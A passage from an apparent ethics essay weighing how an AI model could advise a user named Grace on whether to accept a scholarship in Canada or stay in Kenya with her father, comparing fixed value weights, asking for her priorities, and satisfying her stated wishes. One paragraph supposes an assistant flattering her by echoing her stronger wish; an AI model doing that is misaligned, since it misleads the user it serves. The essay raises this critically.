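If the three goods have equal weight, accepting scores 6.3 and declining scores 5.7, so the assistant tells Grace to go. If family has a weight of one half and the other two have a quarter each, accepting scores 5.5 and declining scores 6.5, so it tells her to stay. If family has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, accepting scores 8 − 5*w* and declining scores 4 + 5*w*, so the advice changes from going to staying when *w* rises above 0.4.

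We can't learn from any survey or ancient text whether family should count for more or less than 0.4 in Grace's life. An assistant with fixed weights would also give the same answer to a woman who had Grace's prospects but could hardly bear to be in a room with her father. Choosing less Western weights doesn't help, because if a developer set *w* at 0.6, the assistant would tell every daughter in Grace's position to stay at home, in Toronto as well as in Kenya. Still, the list might help Grace notice something she hadn't considered, such as what she would learn by going.

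Suppose the assistant uses the same list but asks Grace how much each good matters to her and what form it takes in her family. She might say that an aunt could do the lifting if someone paid her, and that her father would most miss talking to Grace in the evenings. In that case Grace could do a good deal for him from Canada. Or she might say that in her family a daughter who lives abroad isn't caring for her parents at all, however much money she sends. The assistant could also suggest asking the university whether she could start a year later.

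This seems much better, but the assistant may be too ready to accept the weights Grace gives it. If her uncles have always told her that education is wasted on girls, she may care less about the degree than she otherwise would. The assistant could ask whether she would make the same choice if nobody would be disappointed in her. It should ask this whichever way she is leaning, because her teachers may have taught her to value ambition just as her uncles taught her to value obedience. The assistant would also be letting Grace alone set the weights, when her family may think the decision belongs to all of them. It could encourage her to talk to her parents, who might want her to go.

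Finally, suppose the assistant has no list and goes only by what Grace says she wants. If she had asked for help with a letter declining the scholarship, it would write one, and often that is all a user needs. But Grace asked whether to decline. She wants both to study and to be with her father, so her wishes don't settle the question. An assistant that tries only to satisfy her might agree with whichever wish she expressed more strongly. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that people may prefer flattery to the truth. The assistant would also have no reason to ask about her uncles, or to bring up anything she hadn't said she cared about.

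If the assistant asks Grace about her own priorities and her family's customs, she can also correct it when it misunderstands her. She can't correct a weight she doesn't know about, so the assistant would lose this advantage if it decided what her priorities were as soon as she mentioned Kenya. If she has talked to her parents, found out that she can't start later, and still wants to decline, the assistant should help her write the letter, even if everyone who built it would have gone to Canada.
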